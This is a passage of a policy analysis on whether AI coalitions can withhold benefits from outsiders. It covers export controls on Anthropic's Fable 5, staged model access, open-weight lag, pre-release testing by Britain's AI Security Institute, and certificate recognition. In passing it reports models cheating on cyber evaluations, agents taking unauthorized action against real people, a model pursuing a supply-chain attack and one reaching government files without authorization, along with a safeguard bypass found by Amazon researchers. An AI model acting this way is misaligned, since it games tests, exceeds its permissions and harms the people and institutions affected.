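| June 12 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 | No customers | Over 100 US organizations |
| July 1 | Customers worldwide | The same US organizations, with wider access under discussion |

Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government in exchange for the US lifting export controls on Fable 5 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*).

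### What the government and the company said

The directive followed a warning from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a way to make Fable identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, gives the government's side as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said that the technique made a cyber weapon operable, and that officials turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

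Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the technique had exposed only a few minor flaws, all already known and within the ability of other public models to find. After reviewing the evidence with the government for two weeks, the company added in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that in one case the model had also written code to demonstrate how to exploit a flaw. It gave the same task to eight other models, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight produced the same demonstration. It also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but interrupts more harmless programming work.

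Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but the government hasn't published any evidence that contradicts it. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. He said that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does such evaluations (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic is reporting their opinion fairly, the department's own experts gave the directive little support.

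Officials may also have been concerned about a report, mentioned in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026), that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. The report relied on a single source, and Anthropic said that officials had never raised the matter.

Hoefer describes two ways to decide which models to control. A government can restrict only the models that add to what an adversary could already do, or it can restrict every model with a dangerous ability, even if others have the same ability. He finds the second approach easier to administer, because officials don't need to know what every other model can do. But it is a poor guide for a coalition that wants to influence outsiders, because an outsider who loses access to one model loses almost nothing if eight others can do the same job.

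### Whether answering a question is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a license. The department often sends such letters to stop sales of chip technology to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

The letter cited two legal grounds, a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation against exports that might reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, finds no precedent for using these grounds to require a license for every foreign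 person.

American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even within the United States. Lawyers call this a deemed export, and a typical example is showing secret chip designs to a foreign engineer. It is harder to say whether a company releases its technology when it only answers a foreign national's question.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that access to the model probably isn't an export. The user sees answers but no weights or source code, and the Bureau of Industry and Security has said that potential access to a technology isn't in itself a release. The government could reply that a customer who collects enough answers can train an imitation of the model. But under export law, giving a foreigner in the United States the runnable version of a program isn't a deemed export, even though a programmer can sometimes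 work out the source code from it.

Rozenshtein considers a narrower theory, in which some of the model's answers are themselves controlled technology. Instructions for building a regulated hacking tool might qualify. This theory would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify blocking every foreigner's access only if the model's safeguards couldn't stop such answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

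Rozenshtein called the government's legal position plausible on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The position looked weaker once lawyers could read the letter, because it named the models but no particular kind of answer, and because it contradicted the bureau's earlier advice on remote access. Legion, a legal technology company with Canadian developers, sued on June 23, a week before the controls ended, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers.

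A power can affect what companies do even if its legal basis is doubtful. Kessler told the House committee that developers now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't cooperate voluntarily. A coalition of twenty states would need a firmer legal basis, since each government would have to justify cutting off access in its own courts.

The November 2026 rule on remote access gives the United States more control over part of this business. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule also applies when someone uses the rented chips to train or supply models for companies from China and other listed countries. The government can therefore restrict some model services abroad through the chips they run on, without claiming that a model's answer is an export.

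### Excluding everyone is easy

The June case shows that a state can cut outsiders off from a hosted model within hours, at least if the developer is in its territory and obeys. But the exclusion wasn't selective. Suppose a hosted model is worth 8 a year to each of the ten states in the earlier example. If nine members can exclude the tenth only by switching the model off for everybody, they give up 72 a year to deny it 8, and no outsider would expect them to keep that up for long.

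The directive was especially hard to apply because it depended on nationality. A developer can often see which country a request comes from, but location doesn't establish nationality, since a Canadian may be living in Seattle. The developer could ask for passports and residence permits when people open an account. That would work for people who use the model directly, but it would reduce their privacy and drive away customers who don't want to bother.

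Many people use a model indirectly, through another company's product. A bank may buy an accounting program that sends the bank's questions to Claude, and Claude's developer sees only the software company's account. National Law Review (2026) advised businesses to find every internal tool, automated agent and service for customers that might pass requests to the two models, and to check whether foreign staff could use them. The developer could enforce a nationality rule only by relying on its customers to identify their own users, much as cloud companies rely on resellers.

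A coalition could make this easier by excluding organizations instead of individuals. Lutnick did this on June 26 with an exemption for listed entities "and their foreign national employees" (quoted in Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Anthropic then only had to know which organization held an account, and foreign engineers at listed companies could work as before. A list of approved organizations works well for a hundred institutions that want a specialized tool. A product with hundreds of millions of users would instead need a list of excluded organizations, and those organizations can open accounts under other names.

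A coalition can also tolerate a few outsiders borrowing accounts if it only wants nonmembers to lose most of the benefit. Checks that stop 95% of outsiders' use would keep effective denial high, provided the outsiders had no good substitute. Under a license rule that covers every foreign national, however, a developer that lets one through may have broken the law, so the safe choice is to close the whole service. Members would therefore do better to require reasonable checks from developers than perfect ones.

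The shutdown may also have made hosted models less attractive to foreign governments. Customers in allied countries lost access overnight because of a dispute between an American company and its government. The damage was limited, since other Claude models stayed available and the new ones came back within three weeks. But Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, called the shutdown "a massive wake-up call" in The Spokesman-Review's *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order*. Business Today's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 ban sparks lawsuit against US Commerce Department* reports that the shutdown increased Indian interest in domestic models and computing infrastructure.

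### Access in stages

Developers were already choosing whom to exclude before the directive. In April, Anthropic used Project Glasswing to give an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a small group so that defenders could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. It planned to admit more security organizations and to let some biologists use a version without the biology safeguards. In September, the successor, Mythos 5.1, was still limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

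OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 in stages that June. The government asked it to delay the full public launch, so it began with a small group of vetted partners. LB.ua's *Влада США дозволила Anthropic надати доступ до потужної ШІ-моделі Mythos 5* (2026), based on Reuters reporting, says that OpenAI gave the partners' details to the government. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step. It made the announcement on the day that Lutnick eased the controls on Mythos, so it had already seen what might happen to a developer that didn't cooperate.

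An executive order of June 2 had already set out a voluntary version of this process. Developers may give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release, and work with officials to choose trusted partners who get it early. (Access for testing is a separate matter. Britain's AI Security Institute, for instance, tested Fable's safeguards before the launch.)

Foreign organizations' access depended on American decisions throughout. Glasswing had international partners, but the June 26 exemption went to American institutions, and at the end of the month Anthropic was still negotiating with the US government about restoring the foreign partners' access. An ally could hardly count such access as a benefit of the alliance when the developer and the US government could each refuse it and no agreement specified what the ally had to do to get it.

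These programs also exclude people for a reason that has little to do with club theory. Mythos costs the same as Fable, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (tokens are the short pieces of text in which developers measure use), but Anthropic restricts it because some customers might use it to attack hospitals or banks. A coalition that used the same access to reward states for joining would sometimes have to choose between rewarding members and preventing misuse. A state might accept every obligation and still have security services that nobody should trust with Mythos. The members might also depend on software run by a careful state that refused to join.

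### How long the lead lasts

Access to a frontier model is a reason to join a club only while outsiders have nothing as good. They can catch up by using another company's hosted model, running an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download), or training their own model to imitate the withheld model's answers.

Open-weight models are the most important of these for a coalition, because nobody can withhold the abilities they provide. Once a developer anywhere publishes the weights of a model as good as last year's frontier model, a coalition can withhold from outsiders only the improvement since then. The open-weight lag is the time between a frontier model's release and the publication of an equally good open-weight model.

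The lag depends on the task. One of the eight models that matched Fable in Anthropic's test was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, which has published the weights of earlier Kimi models. Fable therefore had no lead over a Chinese competitor in finding simple software flaws, even in the month of its launch. The test covered only the few flaws in Amazon's report, so it doesn't measure the lag on harder work. Anthropic maintains that Mythos is better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws.

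According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025), the repealed Diffusion Framework controlled the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, but exempted any model less powerful than the best one whose weights were already public. Whenever somebody published the weights of a stronger model, the control would have ended for every model below it. The framework measured power by the number of operations used in training, which is easy to count but doesn't reflect improvements in method.

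Outsiders can also shorten the lag through distillation, in which a developer asks a model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The new model can gain much of the original's ability at a lower cost than independent development, although the developer still needs chips and a capable model to start from. Anthropic says it has detected large-scale distillation attempts. Fable's classifiers divert suspicious requests to the older model, and the company stores all traffic for 30 days to help recognize attacks spread over many requests.

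Copying is harder to prevent when a model has more customers, because a copier can hide among them and divide its questions between many accounts. A service for a hundred vetted organizations is much easier to monitor. Mythos's skill at attacking software should therefore be copied more slowly than Fable's skill at ordinary programming, even though both come from the same weights. A coalition of many states that offered its best model to all their citizens and companies would give copiers plenty of outputs to learn from.

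### Whether a few months are worth it

If the coalition keeps releasing better models, an outsider doesn't catch up for good. It stays behind by about the length of the lag. Suppose the value that a state gets from the best available model, measured per year, grows by 0.5 every month. A state that always uses models a few months old then loses 0.5 a year for each month of lag:

| Lag | Yearly loss to a state outside |
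|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5 |
| 6 months | 3 |
| 12 months | 6 |
| 18 months | 9 |

In the earlier example, joining has a net cost of 7, so model access alone would persuade a state to join only if the lag were at least 14 months. With a six-month lag, models would have to improve more than twice as fast for access alone to be enough. Access could still change a state's decision if the coalition also offered chips or something else of value.

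A delay of a few months matters little for most government work. A ministry can translate documents or answer letters from taxpayers with last year's model. Large projects can often wait too. Anthropic reports that Fable changed the code throughout a 50-million-line program for the payments company Stripe in a day, and that a team would have needed more than two months. A company without access could do such work by hand, or wait half a year for an open-weight model that can do it and still get most of the same saving.

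A short lead is worth more when companies compete directly. Legion claimed in court that a company can't regain the ground it loses while its rivals have a better model. Though made in a lawsuit, the claim is plausible for software companies and financial traders, who earn money by being slightly ahead. These businesses might press their governments to join.

A few months of early access matter most clearly in cybersecurity. Suppose a country gets early access to a model that can find 100 serious flaws in its software, and its engineers can repair 20 a month. If attackers get an equally good model three months later, they will find 40 flaws still open, but if they get it after five months, they will find none. Each better model probably reveals new flaws, so defenders need early access to each one.

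However, much of this benefit also reaches nonmembers. When a Glasswing partner repairs a flaw in a widely used operating system, everyone who installs the update is safer, in any country. Members can restrict access to Mythos, but they can't withhold the repaired software from outsiders without leaving their own companies' foreign customers exposed. A nonmember mainly loses the chance to have Mythos check programs that only it uses, such as its tax system or power grid controls.

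To check its infrastructure's code with a frontier model, a government would have to show the code to a foreign company that keeps a record of the traffic for a month. That record could amount to a list of the weak points in the country's infrastructure. A close ally of the United States might accept this, but many other governments wouldn't, even if a coalition offered them the model for free.

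## Evaluation results and access to models before release

A government that won't give a foreign model access to its code may still want to know what attackers could do to that code with the model's help. It can test the model itself or learn from someone who has tested it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, specializes in pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body evaluates a model before its release.

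In April 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated network attack of 32 steps. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, in three of ten attempts. A test like this involves four goods that a coalition could share. Here they were AISI's published report, any findings that its staff told only to officials or to Anthropic, the access to the model that Anthropic had to grant, and the skill that the staff gained in testing.

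| | Published report | Unpublished finding | Access before release | Testing skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the holder stop nonmembers? | No | Yes, until someone passes it on | Yes | Partly, by leaving them out of joint work |
| Law and the switch | Little force once the report is online | The institute decides, within any promise of secrecy to the developer | The developer decides, and its government may step in | The institute decides whom to train, but staff can resign |
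| Leakage | Immediate | Possibly complete after one message | Slow | Gradual, through shared tools and former staff |
| Replacement | Unnecessary | Outsiders' own tests after release | Tests after release, or of an open-weight model months later | Practice on open-weight models |
| Cost of denial to members | Outsiders go unwarned | Outsiders go unwarned | Fewer testers to find faults | Weaker testing abroad |
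| Can members take it back? | No | No | Yes | No |

### Before and after publication

A published report is a public good. Anyone can read AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers language models released between 2022 and October 2025, so no state would accept obligations in exchange for access.

Until AISI publishes a finding, it can share it with some governments and not others. The UK government says AISI's findings go to AI companies, national security partners and foreign counterparts. If AISI always publishes eventually, the only advantage those counterparts get is learning the findings earlier. Suppose early warnings are worth 8 a year to a state, and the public hears each one a month after members do. With four important new models a year, a nonmember is uninformed for four months out of twelve, so effective denial is about a third. The warnings would have to be worth more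 than 21 a year to outweigh the net cost of 7 from joining in the ten-state example.

Outsiders can also rediscover a finding by testing the model once it is on sale. But they get the version with safeguards, while AISI often tests without them. To learn what the model can do without safeguards, outsiders may have to wait for an equally capable open-weight model. In the summer of 2026, AISI found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

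### The network of institutes

Several governments have set up institutes like AISI, and these have had an international network since November 2024. In December 2025, the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

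The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has loose rules for sharing. Its members "plan" in the *Mission statement* to share the most relevant research results "as appropriate", which lets each member decide what to keep. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) had urged members, in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, to identify the kinds of information they should share. The members' plans to cooperate on research, testing and guidance also fall well short of the common obligations that would make the network a coalition in the sense used here.

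Members have tested models together, though. AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes their third joint test, in July 2025, which followed others in November 2024 and February 2025. One of the earlier exercises examined whether tests work across languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Testing Exercise Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports that members tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. They wrote 6,000 new translated prompts, ran more than 130,000 prompts on cybersecurity and set 40 agentic tasks, in which the model had to take a series of steps by itself. They concluded that tests in fields such as cybersecurity need this kind of cooperation to be accurate in every language.

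The third exercise dealt entirely with agents. According to *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2025), it covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. The report lists participants from every member except the United States. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) explains that members divided the work, and that the European Union's AI Office was one of three that ran the cybersecurity tests. The aim was again to improve testing methods rather than rate particular models.

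Nonmembers can read about these exercises and could repeat the language tests, since anyone can download the two models. The network's first guide to good practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), is also public. AISI (2026) says such guides are meant for outside evaluators in general.

Beyond this, a member mainly gets practice and someone to ask. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four AISI experts trying to get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax. When it refused to answer their questions, they used their own algorithm. A newcomer who stopped at the refusals might have called the chatbot safe. AISI also found that models look more capable when a test allows them more computing power, and that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. An institute that follows a guide correctly can still set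 the computing limit too low or mistake cheating for skill, and it will make fewer such errors if it has run tests alongside people who have already made them.

Even this skill is only partly excludable, because AISI gives much of it away. Its testing software, Inspect, is free, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes use it. Sharing it makes sense, because a competent tester in any country may find a fault in a model that British hospitals use.

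Pairs of states share the benefits that are easier to withhold. In April 2024, Britain and the United States agreed to test models jointly and to share research insights, experts and, according to AISI, access to models. Later that year, their institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. By contrast, AISI summarizes its 2026 agreement with Australia as one to share research findings and good practice, and doesn't mention models. So a member of the network can't assume it will get access to unreleased models.

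### Access by permission

AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. It relies on goodwill, as the American institute originally did. Jackson (2024) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that OpenAI and Anthropic would give the American institute, now CAISI, access to models before and after release. The agreements weren't legally binding.

Companies benefit from taking part in testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI's pre-deployment tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, which developers would rather learn about from AISI than from an attacker. American companies also have reason to avoid conflict with their own government. Kelly, in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, cites reports that Anthropic offered American officials expanded early access to help end the export controls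 of June 2026. Formally voluntary agreements can therefore depend heavily on what the government might do otherwise.

Britain could make no comparable threat. On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first. TNW reports that the Financial Times called this the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. On September 24, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, an official said Washington wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official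 confirmed the request.

The United States dropped the request by October 11, 17 days after the Politico report. If the request was also why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, the exclusion had lasted longer than that. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, had lobbied for the change. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that when asked how long the change would last, he said a country using someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

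The episode shows that access before release is highly excludable. A request was enough to block it, without a license rule or a court order, and no British tester could get around it. As with Mythos in June, however, an ally had no listed condition to meet to regain access, so the denial did nothing to hold a coalition together. The Trump administration had declined to publish its AI security framework, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026), so a state couldn't read the rules and change its behavior to satisfy them.

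Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, told followers that AISI had more capacity than CAISI, so keeping models from the British institute also deprived American officials of a second opinion that Britain was paying for. But only so many institutes should test the same model, because each needs the developer's help and a secure place to run it, and mistakes can be serious. In the summer of 2026, AISI found that agents it was testing had taken sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. It later examined why one model, Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack, which breaks into a supplier's software to reach its customers. If ten institutes each ran such a test, there would be ten chances of an escape. If they divided the tests and pooled the results, they could cover more dangers without adding nearly as much risk.

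### What Britain learned early

The 2026 tests gave the British government a few weeks' head start. Anthropic supplied Mythos Preview in April and AISI published its evaluation the same month, so officials can't have had the results long before everyone else did. OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its launch in early September. On September 28, AISI reported that in simulations Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. If the tests before launch had already shown this, officials could have known about it for over three weeks before it was published.

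Another result came out on December 1. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defenses and no planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours. The network had no human defenders and the models' safeguards were off, so the test doesn't prove that the models could break into any well-defended company, though AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling".

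Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded with public advice to take unneeded services off the internet and deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days. Officials in countries outside the network could read this at the same time as those in Canberra or Tokyo. British officials had the chance to start earlier than others, but a head start helps little if a government is slow to fix vulnerabilities. Two British government pilots had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities by October, and Narayan said that officials were still trying to fix them faster.

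Missing one model also matters less when AISI has tested similar ones. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, told a parliamentary committee in a letter quoted by Mint that the models it did get represented "industry-wide capability jumps". A test of Astra gives defenders a fair idea of what to expect from similar models, including ones that AISI hasn't seen. A nonmember could make the same inference from the published report.

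### Access by law

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, including Article 92, which lets it evaluate a model to check compliance or investigate systemic risks. It can demand access through the developer's interface or other technical means, including source code, and fine a company that refuses. Developers accept this in order to sell to Europeans, so the Commission's access depends on the size of the European market rather than on goodwill or membership of any group.

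Washington would find it harder to block this power with a request. But the Act applies to models on the European market and generally doesn't cover research and testing before a model gets there, which is when AISI's arrangement is most useful. Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organizations, so the Commission may have had no legal right to test it. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did start testing the older Mythos 5 in September, but only after months of talks.

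A coalition could combine the two approaches by making a test before release a condition of sale in every member's market. Kenya or Singapore can't make such a demand alone, because a developer could ignore either market at little cost. As part of a large bloc, they would gain access to models before release, and they would lose it by leaving. The developer's own government could still forbid the test, and the developer would then have to choose between obeying it and selling to the bloc.

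Companies have since offered a different kind of access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators, and his counterpart at OpenAI, Sam Altman, promised to match this. Outside experts working within a company could follow a model during training and internal use, months before a pre-release test. That would help with dangers that arise before any launch, such as an agent escaping from its test environment. But other members of a coalition won't benefit if the evaluators report only to the company, or to the company and Washington. And a voluntary promise by two chief executives gives little assurance to a state that would have to accept lasting obligations in return.

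### Withholding a warning

Refusing to warn an outsider about a dangerous model, like withholding a safety classifier, can hurt the states that refuse. Attackers often work through computers they have already taken over, which may be in any country. Suppose a warning is worth 8 to an outsider, and without it attackers take over the outsider's servers and use them to do damage worth 1 to each of nine members. The members together lose 9 to deny the outsider a benefit of 8. Accidents can also affect members and outsiders alike. In September 2026, Australia disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorized access to files on a government website, and AI-assisted attacks have since hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British ministry.

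A detailed warning can also serve as instructions. An account of how to defeat a model's safeguards, or of an unpatched software flaw, may help attackers more than defenders. This is a good reason to withhold some findings, but fewer than a coalition might like. AISI could tell the world that Astra broke into a hardened network, and what companies should do about it, without listing the steps the model took. The risk of helping attackers is a reason to withhold those steps, but not the fact that a model is dangerous, the kind of systems at risk or the precautions that would help.

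Even for the details, it mostly justifies a delay. Security researchers who find a flaw normally tell whoever can fix it first and publish later, and AISI has worked with the National Cyber Security Centre on adapting this practice to AI safeguards. In October 2026, about 400 scientists proposed something similar, an international registry of serious AI security incidents that would eventually become public, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026).

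The people who can fix a flaw need the details first, and they may work in a nonmember state. A coalition that told all its members about the flaw but not the foreign company that maintains the software would spread dangerous information without getting the software fixed.

Open-weight models are the main case for longer secrecy, because downloaded copies stay in circulation. In October 2026, AISI reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models works as a safeguard, but that further training may undo it. Developers need to know this, but the exact method for undoing the safeguard would stay useful to an attacker for as long as copies of the model exist, so a few trusted institutes might reasonably keep it to themselves. The method would be a poor reward for joining a coalition, because a state that only wants to defend itself loses little without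 it, and members would be unwise to offer it to a state that wants it for anything else.

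## Recognition of standards and certificates

A company can sell a product abroad more easily if foreign governments accept the tests it passed at home. The Common Criteria are a published method for testing the security of computer products such as firewalls. A laboratory in Beijing can download them and follow them exactly when it tests a firewall. But China doesn't belong to the arrangement through which 36 countries recognize Common Criteria certificates, so none of those countries has to accept a certificate issued in Beijing.

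The text of a standard is close to a public good. Some standards bodies charge for copies, but anyone can buy one and follow it. Governments can, however, withhold recognition of a certificate, which is the legal act of accepting it as proof that a product meets their rules. Nobody can smuggle or copy that recognition. Under mutual recognition, each party accepts the other's tests or certificates as its own.

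### From a standard to the border

When a Japanese company wants to sell a radio in Europe, the process has five steps:

1. A standards body writes down what a radio must do and how to measure it.
2. A laboratory in Japan tests the radio by that method.
3. An accreditor vouches for the laboratory's competence, normally before it tests anything, and the Japanese government puts the laboratory on an official list.
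4. A listed body issues a certificate.
5. European officials accept the certificate, because the EU has agreed to rely on the bodies on Japan's list.

A country outside any agreement can complete the first four steps by itself. Only the fifth needs a foreign government's consent.

The radio in this example has to meet European rules. The European Commission's *Recommendation for a Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2026) explains that mutual recognition agreements don't change either side's rules, only whose tests are accepted. The EU has such agreements with Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, Switzerland and the United States. The one with Switzerland covers 20 sectors, while the one with Israel covers only good laboratory practice. The Commission names sectors such as toys and lifts but not AI, though its lists are incomplete.

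Exporters not covered by a recognition agreement pay for tests twice. South Korea has agreements with Canada, Britain, the United States and three other countries, but in many sectors it has none with the EU, so European companies repeat tests that their competitors can skip. The Commission gave this as a reason to open negotiations with Korea. A lack of recognition can therefore lead even a large bloc to negotiate, although here the EU would only have to recognize Korean certificates in return.

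### Why a larger group is worth more

In the ten-state example, suppose developers in every state sell in all ten, and certifying a year's new products costs them 1 in each market. A state that joins saves one repeat test for each existing member. Joining still has a net cost of 7, and recognition is the only benefit members withhold.

| Members already in | Saving to a newcomer | Gain from joining |
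|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | −5 |
| 5 | 5 | −2 |
| 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 8 | 8 | 1 |
| 9 | 9 | 2 |

Each newcomer also saves every existing member 1 unit, so members have no reason to keep the group small. A certificate becomes more useful with every country that accepts it, unlike Buchanan's swimming pool, which gets more crowded as members join.

However, recognition is worth least when a coalition is new. A group of eight would grow to ten, but a group of five couldn't attract a sixth member this way. Founders therefore need either a very large combined market or another benefit to offer at first.

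Refusing recognition is a fairly credible threat. If nine members shut out a tenth state, and it refuses their certificates in return, its developers pay for nine extra tests while each member's developers pay for one. Some of what the outsider's developers pay also goes to the members' laboratories. Developers in a state that left the coalition would face the repeat tests with their next product.

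Members do have one good reason to turn a state away, which is that its laboratories may be careless. If one of ten members certifies a dangerous product, it can be sold in all ten markets. Existing arrangements handle this risk by making it easier for a state to qualify to accept certificates than to issue them.

### Issuers and consumers in computer security

In August 2026 the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement had 36 members. Eighteen, including the United States, Germany, India and Japan, issued certificates, and the other 18, including Britain, Israel and Ukraine, only accepted them. Membership had grown from 28 in June 2017, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*, and the organizers announced each new member as a gain for the arrangement's "longevity and strength".

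To become an issuer, a state sets up a national scheme with licensed laboratories, and experts from existing issuers observe the scheme during a trial certification. This can take years. Poland joined as a consumer in December 2018 and became an issuer in February 2023.

Governments also limit how thorough an evaluation they will recognize, and the limit is higher where they have agreed in detail on what to check. Evaluation Assurance Levels, which run from 1 to 7, measure how thoroughly a laboratory has checked a product. Under the rules in Common Criteria's *Certified Products*, members recognize certificates up to level 2, or up to level 4 if the product follows a collaborative Protection Profile, a set of requirements that an international group of experts has written for that type of product. If a laboratory does a deeper evaluation without such a profile, other members need to credit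 it only up to level 2.

A more closely tied group can recognize certificates at higher levels. The testing firm atsec can certify products up to level 5 under a common EU scheme. In March 2026, that scheme replaced the EU's national schemes for new certificates.

Issuing certificates has limited value for some members. Britain stopped in 2019 because demand for British certificates was low and the government thought that evaluating individual products mattered less and less to overall security. New Zealand also moved to consumer status, to reflect how little of the work it was doing. Both still accept other members' certificates.

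A British company that wants a certificate can go to a laboratory in Germany or the Netherlands, and so can a company from a country outside the arrangement. This greatly reduces what members can withhold from outsiders. When nobody recognizes an outside country's certificates, its laboratories lose business and its exporters lose some convenience, but the exporters can still reach the members' markets by paying a member's laboratory.

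### Accepting data in chemical safety

The OECD, an organization of 38 mostly rich countries, runs a similar arrangement for chemicals, called Mutual Acceptance of Data. It covers safety tests on products such as pesticides, medicines and industrial chemicals. Seven nonmembers take part fully: Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand.

The OECD sets three conditions for accepting a study. The laboratory must have followed the OECD's test guidelines and laboratory rules, a national authority must have inspected the laboratory, and that authority must have passed an OECD evaluation. A country whose authority has passed can run tests for all the other countries. Countries don't have to accept data from a country whose authority hasn't passed, even if it is an OECD member.

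According to the OECD, a country from outside the organisation first becomes a provisional adherent, which must accept the other countries' data while they have no duty to accept its own. Its officials attend training courses and observe inspections elsewhere. Three foreign experts then visit, and if their report satisfies the other countries, the OECD can invite the country to become a full adherent. This order prevents a country from gaining guaranteed acceptance of its data before it has accepted the others' data and passed the review.

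The OECD's *Testing of chemicals* credits the data system with saving about €309 million a year. In the study behind this figure, OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management*, it is the net saving from the OECD's whole chemicals program. The difference is small, because almost all of the saving comes from tests that companies didn't have to repeat. Pesticides account for most of it:

11 new pesticides × €21.5 million × 2.5 further regions × 35% = €207 million

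The first two numbers are the pesticides introduced each year and the cost of testing one. Companies sell each pesticide in 3.5 regions on average, so 2.5 regions remain after the first. The 35% is the share of foreign test data that regulators would refuse without the system. The OECD estimated this share from a survey of companies and calls the estimate conservative, but nobody can observe the true share, and the saving would double if it were 70%. The data are from 2016 to 2018.

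The program costs about €8 million a year to run, far less than it saves, but the saving is a small reward by the standards of AI policy. Spread over 45 countries, it comes to less than €7 million each, whereas permission to buy another 50,000 chips was worth $375 million in the earlier example. Countries have joined because membership requires little beyond competent laboratories and inspectors, so the program's growth isn't evidence that a state would limit its AI industry in exchange for recognition.

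The delay might matter more to AI developers than the fee. If a model leads its competitors for six months and a second country takes three months to repeat the tests, the developer loses half of its lead in that market. Recognizing the first country's tests would avoid that delay, so recognition could be worth far more to a frontier developer than to a pesticide maker.

### AI certificates in Europe

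The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a check that a product meets the rules, before a company can sell a high-risk system such as software that screens job applicants. Where the Act calls for an outside assessor, a "notified body" does the assessment. According to the European Commission's *Article 39* page, a body in a non-EU country can take this role only if its country has an agreement with the EU and the body meets the EU's requirements or equivalent ones.

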